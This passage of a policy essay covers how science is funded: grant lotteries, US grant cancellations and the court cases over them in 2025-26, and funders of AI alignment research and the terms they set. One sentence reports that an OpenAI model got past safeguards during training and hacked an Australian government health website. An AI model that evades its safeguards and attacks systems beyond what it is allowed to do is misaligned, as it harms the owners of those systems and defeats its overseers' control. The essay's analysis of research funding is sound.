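| Mission-directed | Usually a government agency | Whether it reaches its practical aim, or shows that the aim is out of reach |
| Engaged public | Scientists with a community or patient group | The group's own assessment |
| Private-interest | Companies | Companies mostly pay, so public accountability matters less |
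| Regulatory | The needs of regulators | Independent researchers run the trials, with fees from companies |
| Big Science infrastructure | Scientists and politicians | A "science court" hears the case for and against |
| Curiosity-based | Scientists | A lottery among competent proposals |

Sarewitz's missions would fit in the first two rows. Douglas's best new example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that spent over $10 billion to develop and produce COVID-19 vaccines. It is stronger evidence for medical missions than anything Sarewitz had in 2016. The government knew what it wanted and bought vaccines before anyone knew they would work, much as the Pentagon had bought early transistors. But scientists had spent decades on messenger RNA and coronaviruses before the programme began. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for her RNA work, had struggled to get grants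 for it.

Douglas wants reviewers of curiosity-based research to check only whether proposals are competent, and then to choose among the competent ones at random. Applicants would no longer have to promise benefits they cannot foresee, and they would waste less time. If 100 scientists each put $10,000 worth of effort into competing for ten grants of $100,000, their combined effort is worth as much as the grants. Douglas cites a suggestion in *Nature* that real grant systems may have passed this point.

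She would also let scientists enter the lottery with a registered report, in which a journal reviews the method and agrees to publish before anyone collects data. A scientist then gains nothing by making a dull result look exciting. This directly addresses the bias Sarewitz complains about, without giving the research a technological purpose.

The lottery has drawbacks. An outstanding scientist could be unlucky several times running, though Douglas suggests reducing that risk with separate funding for people rather than projects. Many projects also fit more than one row. Slamon's work was both medical research for patients and a test of an idea about how tumours grow, so an applicant in his position would have to choose which row to be assessed under.

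### The version that survives

In his reply to the letters, Sarewitz gave up the most sweeping form of his argument. He wrote that governments should support the pursuit of knowledge for its own sake and that such research should be "insulated from calls for relevance". He suggested, borrowing from Weinberg, that it be treated as overhead and given a fixed fraction of all other technical spending. He still thought such research was a poor foundation for a public enterprise meant to improve people's lives.

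There is good support for the narrower claim that a sponsor wanting a particular result should steer research towards it when the sponsor can recognise success and enough of the science already exists. The sponsor should give users a real say, and it does even better if it can also buy the product. These conditions fit jet engines and COVID-19 vaccines well, but breast cancer in 1992 much less well. Steering research is also different from spending more on a list of technologies. In *The Science Policy We Deserve* (2020), Sarewitz took that year's Senate bill proposing $100 billion for technology research as a sign that nobody cares about science policy analysis unless it provides reasons for more money.

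The narrower claim would divide the old social contract in two. Scientists working on missions would promise benefits and accept direction, while those following their curiosity would keep their autonomy but stop promising benefits. Douglas agrees that the government should fund curiosity-driven research because people care about knowledge, but it might get much less money on those terms. Sarewitz compares it to space travel, public monuments and support for the arts, none of which Congress funds on the scale of basic research. The patent studies suggest that he undervalues what such research contributes to later inventions, but neither he nor Douglas says what share of funding it should get.

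## Who can enforce the terms when government changes them

Sarewitz and Douglas both proposed new bargains between scientists and the government, but scientists cannot plan around a bargain that the government can drop at will. For decades they seldom had to ask whether it could, because agencies normally kept paying for grants they had awarded, even when Congress cut budgets and cancelled projects. In 2025 the second Trump administration began cancelling grants in large numbers, and scientists had to find out which of their expectations a court or Congress would enforce.

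### Project Mohole

An earlier dispute had shown how little either side had written down. In 1957 a group of earth scientists proposed drilling through the seabed to the Earth's mantle. The National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $1.5 million, and in 1961 a ship drilled 183 metres into the seabed off Mexico, in water more than 3,500 metres deep. Its crew held the ship in place with four outboard motors, a method that offshore drillers later adopted.

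According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Mohole Moments* (2026), cost estimates for the next phase, a much deeper hole, rose from as little as $5 million to more than $110 million, while the project's scientific goals shifted and its management faltered. In the summer of 1966 Donald Rumsfeld, then a Republican congressman, claimed that the drilling contractor's family had made improper donations to a political fund for President Johnson. On 24 August the Senate joined the House in ending the project. The spending bill that ended it also forced the Foundation to cut $10 million from basic research, AIP reported.

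The scientists had expected to run the project their own way once the government agreed to pay, and Congress had expected them to be careful with money. Walter Munk, who had helped start the project, said in 2010 that he had been foolish to think they could "go home and do our favorite science" while everything went to plan. The contractor had a written contract, which would normally entitle it to payment for work already done, but the geophysicists had no agreement that obliged Congress to finish the hole.

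### What a grant agreement promises

The social contract for science is unwritten, but an individual grant is a written agreement in which a university accepts a project, a budget, a period and conditions. In the 1960s officials argued over whether a grant was a gift or a kind of contract. In August 2025 the Supreme Court treated grants as contracts when it decided which court should hear disputes about them, and this left the researchers worse off.

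Following executive orders from the President, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) cancelled grants that it linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), gender identity or COVID-19. The sum at stake was $783 million (Fierce Biotech, *Supreme Court greenlights $783M in NIH grant cuts*). The trial judge, William Young, called the cancellations "breathtakingly arbitrary and capricious" (Stohr, 2025, *Supreme Court Lets US Cut Millions in NIH Grants*). He threw out both the cancellations and the internal guidance behind them.

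In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), four justices would have left Young's whole ruling in force during the appeal and four would have suspended all of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's split vote decided the outcome. In her preliminary view, a district court could hear a challenge to the guidance, but claims over cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government.

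Suppose a biologist loses her grant because of unlawful guidance. A district court can strike down the guidance, but that does not restore her grant. Her university has to go to the claims court for that, and Barrett acknowledged that the university might have to bring the two cases one after the other. By the time it wins any money, her staff may have left and her experiment may be impossible to resume.

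The Court also found that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it had to keep paying during the appeal. The researchers had argued that they could not continue without federal money, and the Court reasoned that they therefore could not repay it if they lost.

### Grants and free speech

Researchers at the University of California did better by relying on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Agencies had ended more than $900 million of the university's grants between January and July 2025, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). Officials searched applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The researchers' lawyers said the cancelled projects included one on how the diversity of leaves affects aquatic insects. NIH also ended a $36 million dementia study for focusing on diversity, a focus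 it had required of applicants during Trump's first term. It restored the grant after CalMatters reported this.

District Judge Rita Lin ordered three agencies to reinstate grants in June 2025, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her order in May 2026. The administration argued that a government acting as a patron may pay for the viewpoints it prefers. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* explains that the Ninth Circuit distinguished between declining to fund a programme at all and rejecting particular applicants for their views. The court thought the agencies had probably done the latter. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which leaves the ruling in force without endorsing it. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reported that about $59 million remained to be paid on the grants still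 in dispute.

This protection does not cover everyone. The Ninth Circuit sent grantees without a free-speech claim to the claims court, according to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026). The Fourth Circuit has lifted an injunction against the same two executive orders. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reported that the First Circuit's judges seemed to doubt that the dispute over more than $2 billion of Harvard's grants belonged in the claims court, but they had not yet ruled. A physicist whose agency stops prioritizing neutrino research would probably have only her grant agreement to rely on.

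An agency might also avoid a free-speech claim by closing a whole programme. In April 2026 NSF announced that it would eliminate its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, which awards about $247 million a year, nearly two-thirds of all federal grants in those fields. A White House spokesperson contrasted the "hard sciences" with "ideologically-driven 'social sciences'". Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* reports that researchers sued in November, arguing that the laws governing the Foundation repeatedly direct it to support the social sciences. The case will test whether those laws can protect a field that the president dislikes.

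### The cap on overhead

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution a flat rate of 15 percent for overhead. A university with a negotiated rate of, say, 60 percent receives $60,000 for overhead on $100,000 of eligible direct costs. The flat rate would have reduced that to $15,000. NIH relied on a regulation that lets an agency depart from negotiated rates for a class of awards.

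States, universities and medical associations sued the same month. A district court blocked the cap in March, and the First Circuit upheld its decision on 5 January 2026. Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026) reports that the court found the cap both conflicted with the government's own grant regulations and violated a condition that Congress had attached to the health department's funding every year since 2018. Congress had added the condition after the first Trump administration proposed a 10 percent cap. Judge Kermit Lipez, quoted by Law&Crime, wrote that Congress "went to great lengths" to stop NIH from replacing negotiated rates with a uniform one. NIH therefore had to keep using negotiated rates, but Congress has to renew the condition each year.

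Universities knew that the old system was hard to defend, partly because the Stanford affair had made overhead look like a slush fund. In 2025 ten national associations of universities and research institutes formed a group to design a replacement, and Kelvin Droegemeier, science adviser in Trump's first term, led it. The group's Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model would charge more of the overhead to the projects that cause it. If a project needs secure data storage and space for animals, for example, those costs would appear in its budget, and a smaller general charge would cover the rest.

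The FAIR model resembles a real renegotiation because each side would gain something. The government would see more clearly what it was paying for, and universities could recover costs well above 15 percent. The drawback is more bookkeeping, since someone still has to decide how much of a building's electricity each project used. The universities had a stronger bargaining position than usual because the courts had stopped NIH from imposing its own terms while the universities worked on theirs.

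### Political review of grants

An executive order of August 2025 required agencies to have senior political appointees review grants for consistency with the President's priorities. It rested on the President's authority over the executive branch. Before the order, peer reviewers for the National Science Foundation advised its scientific staff, who usually took their advice. Under the order, an appointee could overrule a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

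On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a government-wide rule that would let appointees approve, reject or end grants. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported at least 164,000 comments on the rule, though Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) had earlier reported almost half a million. In September Congress used a temporary funding law to stop the budget office from finishing the rule before mid-December.

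Parts of the proposal have spread despite this delay. More than 100 organisations complained to Congress in November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules, and that NASA and three other departments were trying to add parts of the proposal to their own grant policies. The organisations argued that agencies were bypassing a restriction that both parties in Congress had supported.

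The proposal would also give agencies more power to cancel projects that no longer match the President's priorities. Universities can sue in the claims court to enforce a grant agreement, but the change could weaken that protection, because the government drafts the agreement and an agency that ends a grant on grounds the agreement allows has not broken it.

The government has added other conditions. National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* describes DEI certifications, some of which cover a whole institution rather than the funded project. Under one proposal, a university seeking money for a telescope might have to certify that its scholarships and hiring comply with the administration's reading of discrimination law. A false certification could expose the university to fraud claims.

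### The National Science Board

On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email. The Act of 1950 let the President appoint the Board's members, as Truman wanted, but also required the Board's approval for many of the director's decisions.

The White House first gave no reason for dismissing members of the National Science Board. It then cited *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that officials not confirmed by the Senate may exercise significant authority only if a Senate-confirmed superior can review their decisions. Board members needed Senate confirmation until 2011, when Congress removed the requirement to save time. Julia Phillips, one of the dismissed members, said that to comply with *Arthrex*, the Board already described its positions as recommendations (Taylor, 2026, *Administration Explains National Science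 Board Firing as Criticism Grows*).

The constitutional problem with how National Science Board members are appointed may be real, but firing them did not fix it. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR that if *Arthrex* applies, removing the members "leaves it unaddressed", since any replacements would have the same powers and would also lack Senate confirmation (*Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack*, 2026). Congress could solve the problem by requiring confirmation again.

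The Foundation has also lacked a confirmed director since April 2025. FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote* reported that in November 2026 a Senate committee scheduled a vote on Trump's nominee, Jim O'Neill, without first holding a public hearing. Keivan Stassun, an astronomer who had served on the Board, feared that the budget office could now run the agency directly.

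### Budgets

Congress protected the National Science Foundation's total budget better than it protected the people who distributed the money. AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026) reports that Congress rejected a cut of more than half to the agency's 2026 budget. The administration proposed a similar cut for 2027. Neither House nor Senate appropriators accepted it in full, and in November the government was still operating under the temporary spending law.

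But an appropriation does not determine which scientists receive the money. Even if Congress holds the budget steady, the Foundation can spend it on different fields, or on fewer and larger grants. The Foundation also lost about a third of its staff between the start of 2025 and May 2026, leaving fewer people to run reviews and manage awards.

### The dispute over democratic control

The administration's best argument, which Truman made in 1947, is that the public pays for research, so people whom voters can remove should control the money. Some conservatives add that scientists broke the bargain first. The American Mind's *Modern Science's Broken Bargain* argues that federal money has not protected free inquiry at universities as Bush promised it would. The Washington Examiner's *You're fired* accuses the dismissed Board of giving way to politics and groupthink.

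Some of these complaints have merit, since universities have been slow to deal with unreliable research and insular peer review. But the cancelled grants are weak evidence that scientists broke the contract. The leader of the dementia study included diverse patients because the government asked for them. If one administration makes something a condition of a grant and the next treats it as misconduct, the scientist has not broken any agreement.

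In *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, M. Anthony Mills accepts that science needs more democratic accountability and warns the President's critics against simply restoring the old Board. He objects to putting the President in charge because policy would swing between ideologies every four to eight years. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that research takes 8 to 15 years to clearly raise productivity, so a long line of work would have to continue through at least two presidential elections before it had that effect. Mills would give Congress the larger role, since its members represent a wider range of views and have to compromise.

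Political review also makes less use of expert knowledge. An appointee who reads a summary usually cannot judge, as a geneticist can, whether a proposed experiment would work, and a keyword search cannot distinguish research on leaf diversity from a diversity hiring policy. Senator Proxmire's awards had the same weakness in the 1970s, but he could only ridicule a grant. The proposed rule would give the executive branch the kind of veto that the failed Bauman amendment would have given Congress.

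Elected officials have a strong claim to decide how much to spend, and on which fields and problems. Their claim to choose among individual proposals is much weaker. It is weakest when they cancel work already under way, because taxpayers have paid for part of an experiment and may get no result.

### Which protections held

| Protection | Where it held by November 2026 | Where it failed or was still untested |
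| --- | --- | --- |
| Appropriations laws | NSF's total budget, NIH's overhead rates, a delay to the grant rule | The choice of individual grants |
| The First Amendment | University of California grants that agencies ended over perceived viewpoints | Grants that agencies end for other reasons |
| Grant agreements | The right to seek money in the claims court | Getting a project restarted in time |
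| The laws governing NSF | Nowhere yet | The Board's dismissal; the social sciences case |
| Custom | Nowhere on its own | The Board's independence, deference to peer review |

Lawsuits worked when scientists could cite a specific text, such as the condition on overhead or the First Amendment, but no plaintiff won by arguing that the government had always left such decisions to scientists. Moreno, in *The Rise and Unraveling of America's Science Pact*, is puzzled that so many people in science, himself included, failed to see how exposed the system was to politics. They may have missed it because custom had worked so well. Presidents of both parties had mostly left grant decisions to the agencies, so few scientists had asked Congress to write the practice into law.

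A statute also needs somebody to enforce it. The 1950 Act gave the National Science Board considerable power over the director, but once the President had dismissed the members, nobody was left on the Board to use it. The limit on overhead changes was stronger because any university that stood to lose money could sue. Congress had also written it in response to the 2017 proposal, years before universities needed it in court.

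## Who funds AI alignment research now, and on what conditions

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, including when the systems become more capable. In 2026 their money came from governments, philanthropists and the companies that build the systems, on quite different conditions. Scientists who lost federal grants in 2025 could appeal to statutes, signed agreements and decades of custom, but alignment researchers have little custom behind them because their main funding programmes are only a few years old.

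### Two alignment projects

The AI Security Institute is the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes several projects that the Institute and its partners support.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the first component might propose that it is, and the second would test that claim against the evidence. The system also tracks the sources of its information, so it can give a clinical trial more weight than a forum post. LawZero trains the checker to have as little "agency" as possible. It should assess claims without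 pursuing goals of its own, which would make it less likely to deceive the people who rely on it.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many different settings of those numbers can do equally well on the training examples, and developers cannot easily predict which one training will produce. Two models might pass the same tests, yet one might behave badly in a situation the tests left out. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca have developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could let researchers estimate in advance how likely each kind of outcome is. The project will try it at a larger scale and examine whether it can help researchers steer training towards models that behave as intended.

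Both projects are what Donald Stokes called use-inspired basic research. The Stanford physicists want to understand how training works, and they also want safer models.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, the fund behind these grants, on 30 July 2025. The Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the initial sum at over £15 million. The first partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the AI company Anthropic.

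In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that total funding had risen to £27 million and that the first 60 projects, in eight countries, had been selected. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and would average about £450,000 if the whole sum went to those 60 projects.

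More than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries competed for Alignment Project funding. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, lists five criteria: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. The Institute assigned "research sponsors", who chose 101 of the short first applications and spent several weeks helping those applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel then reviewed the revised proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

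Most of the selection therefore happened at the first stage, which eliminated about 700 applicants. The published timetable allowed one week for this stage, and unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. The later review was more thorough, and keeping the sponsors off the final panel was sensible because they had helped to write the proposals.

The fund's advisory board has seven members:

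- Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal
- Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University
- Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln of Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation
- Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar of New York University.

Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant, and Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which contributed money. In 1947 Truman worried that people who advise a fund might also benefit from it, and the same concern applies here. The Institute's answer resembles his because its rules leave decisions to the selection board and call for conflicts of interest to be considered from the first stage.

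### Whether company money affects the choice

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. This is believable for the first round, because applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution.

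OpenAI's statement describes one grant and does not bind the company in future. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", so a company could help choose projects without breaking any rule. It could also steer the field by funding the good proposals closest to its own needs, as the Navy could in the 1950s.

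OpenAI says independent teams should test ideas that may not fit any company's plans, because today's dominant methods might fail as systems improve. That is a good argument for outside research, and also for letting people outside the companies choose what to study.

### What grant holders agree to

*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) describes funding that comes with conditions but is not a contract. Researchers sign a funding agreement that is "typically not negotiable", although other members of the funding coalition may use different terms. The fund covers all eligible costs but normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. Researchers usually have a monthly call with their research sponsor, and they submit a final report, which the fund checks against what they promised. If they cannot finish, the funders may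 ask for some of the money back.

This is much closer supervision than Bush wanted or the Mansfield Amendment required. But milestones mainly show whether the work is happening. A mathematician can deliver a flawed proof on time, so somebody still has to check it.

The researchers own any inventions, as universities do under the Bayh-Dole Act. The fund receives a free, worldwide licence to use the results and can extend that licence to others. If a project finds a better way to detect deception in a model, the fund could let every AI developer use it.

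Rules on publication are less clear. The Institute told applicants that restrictions would depend on the funder and the project, and advised them to check before releasing results. A start-up can sell a share of the company to venture capitalists instead of taking a grant, and these investors may want to keep commercially valuable findings private. The fund therefore has no general rule that results must be public, although Merton thought scientists owed it to each other to share their results.

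The fund also offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models over the internet. DIGIT reported at the launch that the computing credits could total £5 million. Credits are enough to train small models or query a large one, but examining the inner workings of a company's newest model usually also requires the company's permission.

### The missing second round

The February announcement promised a second round that summer, and in March the AI Security Institute still said in *Our priority research areas* that applications should reopen then. By mid-August, however, the Institute said in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

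The notice gives no reason for the change. Several members of the Institute's alignment team, which had run the fund, had left in June to start a research organisation called Resolution. They included Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist. Their departure may have made a second round harder to run, but the timing alone does not show that it caused the change.

The Institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. A researcher who spent the spring revising a proposal was relying on a press release and a web page, neither of which was enforceable. The 60 existing grant holders are better protected because they have signed agreements.

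### Other public programmes

Britain has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA announced the programme in 2024, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts it at £59 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and on how safe AI would fit into society.

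The AI Security Institute also opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025, worth £5 million according to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Its grants go up to £200,000, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* says they can support research on cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Research on stopping criminals from using a chatbot is useful for safety but not necessarily alignment research, because the chatbot may be doing exactly what its user intends.

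In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the successor to ARPA, have started a joint programme called AI Forge, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Black Engineer's *All AI News and AI Intelligence* reports that the programme aims for AI that is dependable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure against interference by adversaries.

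The first two aims overlap heavily with alignment. But the programme exists to serve national security, so military users' needs will probably shape what counts as reliable. The agencies began by asking universities to describe what research they could do, with answers due by 22 June 2026. Such a request awards no money, so it is not evidence of how much the agencies will spend.

### Money for using AI in science

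Announcements about "AI research" often cover very different work. A biologist who uses AI to predict the shape of a protein is doing AI-enabled science. A computer scientist who tests whether the same system hides its mistakes is doing work closer to alignment research. The biologist may receive a large grant from an AI programme without making any AI system safer.

Most of the big American announcements in 2026 were of the first kind, or more general still. NSF presented its new AI Infrastructure Hubs as a way to give researchers, students and teachers more computing power for scientific discovery, and ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* puts their cost at $100 million. The $1.5 billion in that headline covers physics, biology, astronomy and other fields, and FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding* reports that it depends on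 Congress appropriating the money. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission also aims for American leadership in "AI-enabled scientific discovery", according to the department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*.

Other grants pay for new kinds of AI. The Army is giving a group led by the University of Maryland $7.5 million over five years to study star-shaped brain cells as a model for future systems. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project is worth the same amount, but the Maryland group's work may make AI more capable without making it easier to control.

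### Philanthropy

The largest grant came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, which Irving and his colleagues had just founded. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). By Transformer's count, Coefficient Giving had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer receives most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

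Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The decision took six weeks, whereas applicants to the Alignment Project waited about five months between the deadline and the public announcement of the awards. A philanthropist can move faster partly because it can choose one organisation it trusts. Resolution's research directors will have wide freedom to choose topics and staff, much as Bush's medical advisers wanted schools to have under a block grant. The drawback is that much depends on one funder's judgement of one group, and Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far.

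Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone do harm. It expects getting access to models to be harder than publishing. Companies may withhold their most advanced models from outsiders who lack strong security, and in some cases others may also have a say in who gets access. Resolution can use its grant to pay for security and ordinary commercial access, but the grant cannot require a company to share an unreleased model.

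Other groups have several donors. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The money will pay for research and for building up the field, such as by bringing in new researchers.

### The companies' own teams

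OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment, but it gives no figure. It says its own staff concentrate on work that needs its newest models and a lot of computing. Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because much of this work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Resolution calls this today's primary alignment technique, but it also makes a chatbot pleasant to use, so an accountant could reasonably record the cost under safety or product development.

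Resolution's founders think that research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. They had an interest in saying so, since they were recruiting staff and raising money at the time. But OpenAI concedes part of the point in its argument for outside research.

The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | Alignment Project | Challenge Fund | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | OpenAI's own teams |
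| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | £27 million | £5 million | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Undisclosed |
| Period | First grants announced in February 2026 | Opened in March 2025 | Announced in July 2026 | Continuing |
| Who selects projects | A selection board, after review by a panel | AI Security Institute | Resolution's research directors | OpenAI |
| What researchers must publish | No general rule; a final report goes to the fund | No general rule; progress reports go to the Institute | Resolution's own policy is to publish by default | OpenAI decides |
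| Who supplies models and computing | Amazon and other providers | The Institute, in some cases | Resolution buys them, and companies control access to the newest models | OpenAI |

### How large the sums are

There is no reliable total for spending on alignment research. Adding up the Alignment Project, ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant and FAR.AI's commitments gives roughly $250 million. That figure combines funding for different periods and may count some of it twice, since ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project. It leaves out many smaller grants and everything companies spend on their own teams, which could be more than all the rest.

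Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment. At that rate, they spend as much as the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) in less than an hour, and the $250 million in under six hours.

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because those data centres also serve ordinary customers, and a theorist needs far less equipment than a company training a large model. A more informative comparison would be between what each company spends on making its models safer and on making them more capable, but the companies would have to publish both figures and agree on how to separate them.

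## What a public bargain for alignment research would have to contain

The postwar bargain had two sides, a government that paid and scientists who did the research. A bargain for alignment research would also have to include the few companies that own the most capable AI models, because outsiders can study those models only as far as the companies allow. Physicists who wanted a bigger accelerator could ask the government to build one, whereas alignment researchers need access to models owned by companies whose safety claims they may contradict.

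### Harm avoided as the benefit

Bush promised medicines, weapons and jobs, which people could at least look for later. Alignment researchers would promise that something bad will not happen. If it doesn't, nobody can easily tell whether the research prevented it or it was never going to happen. Governments and companies spent heavily to repair old software before the year 2000, and when few systems failed, people disagreed about whether the repairs had worked or had been unnecessary.

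Small failures are easier to observe. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, an incident that came to light in September 2026. Better alignment should make such incidents rarer, and somebody could count them. But a falling count could also mean that companies report less or that models have become harder to catch, and it would be weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

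Researchers could more honestly promise methods that developers can use, tests that expose failures, and warnings when a problem looks too hard. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues admit in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the main problems in time. A researcher who shows that a popular safety method fails would therefore have kept the bargain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a government-run effort to build AI that matches people at most tasks. The project would keep checking whether it was on track to control systems more intelligent than humans, and would remain able to turn away from rapid development if it was not.

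It is easier to agree on what to study than on how to judge the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts research into areas such as assessing risk and building trustworthy systems. A funder can use such a list to decide whether a proposal is relevant, but not to tell whether the finished work has made anyone safer.

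### What £100 million would have to achieve

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a government spends £100 million on alignment research, and that losing control of advanced AI would cost £10 trillion, a little over three years of Britain's economic output. The spending breaks even if it lowers the probability of that loss by

£100 million ÷ £10 trillion = 1 in 100,000.

Nobody could tell whether the researchers had hit that target, even though it sounds easy. If the risk started at 1 percent, they would have to reduce it to 0.999 percent. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a conventional trial would need more than 1.5 billion worlds with the research and as many without it. Weinberg's mouse experiment had the same problem, and here there is only one world to observe.

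If the research also helped companies build dangerous systems sooner and raised the risk by 1 in 100,000, the harm would equal the cost of the grant, and nobody could detect that increase either. Any programme could claim to pass the test, because no evaluator could refute a claimed reduction that small.

Economists have made a more careful case for spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Most of his scenarios justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI's existential risk, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year, over a thousand times the roughly $250 million that the main alignment funders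 have committed over several years. Jones also notes that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from COVID-19.

His calculation gives the amount worth paying for research that works. The right amount depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody can measure. The terms of a bargain therefore have to rest on things people can observe, so payment cannot depend on a reduction in risk.

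### Freedom and access

Bush wanted scientists to choose their own problems because nobody could predict which research would prove useful. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to alignment, since researchers disagree about which methods will still work on more capable systems. But this freedom is limited if researchers cannot examine the newest models. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make developers give outside auditors access to a model from the start of its development, including its inner workings and permission to train it further. Their proposal is for auditors, and extending it to researchers with public grants is an inference from the same argument, since both need to study a system before it is too late to change it.

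Publication also poses a problem, because a method for keeping a model on task for several days could help its developer control it but could also help a competitor build a more capable one. Resolution publishes by default after checking for harmful uses, and a public programme could do the same. It would also have to decide who does the checking, because the company that supplied the model could use that role to suppress an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

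Time may also be short. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to do all of their companies' AI research by 2028, and that a simple forecast by the research organisation METR puts the automated share of such work above 99 percent by 2032. The report adds that Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced in November that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, looked likely in 2027. Federal research has taken longer to raise productivity than any of these forecasts allows, so a bargain on the postwar timetable could come too late.

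Gan (2026) finds in a mathematical model that safety research should mostly come early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). This conclusion can fail if safety research becomes much more productive over time, as it might once AI systems do most of it. Since nobody knows whether that will happen, a sensible programme would fund some work that could finish within a year and some that could take ten.

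### Evidence of honest work

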